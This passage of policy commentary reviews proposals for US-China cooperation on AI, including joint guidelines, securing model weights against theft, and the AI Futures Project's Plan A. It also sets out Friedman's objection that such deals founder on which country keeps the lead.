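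The American think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. Separately, it wants American agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Rosen and Covino propose a similar pilot. The United States and China could draw on that work to write a joint standard against theft by terrorists without revealing their models, although the United States might hesitate to help China keep out American spies.

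The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, proposes a far more ambitious approach in its Plan A. The two countries would regulate frontier AI together and be open enough about their research that neither had to fear the other racing ahead. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this kind of openness. Weight security would then mainly have to stop outsiders, as Anthropic's policy already allows.

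Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a shared danger doesn't settle which country stays ahead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Protecting models from terrorists requires much less bargaining, because neither side has to give up its position in the race. But SL5 would also reduce what each government could learn by stealing from the other, so adopting it would require either the harder bargain Friedman describes or a decision by one side to go ahead alone.
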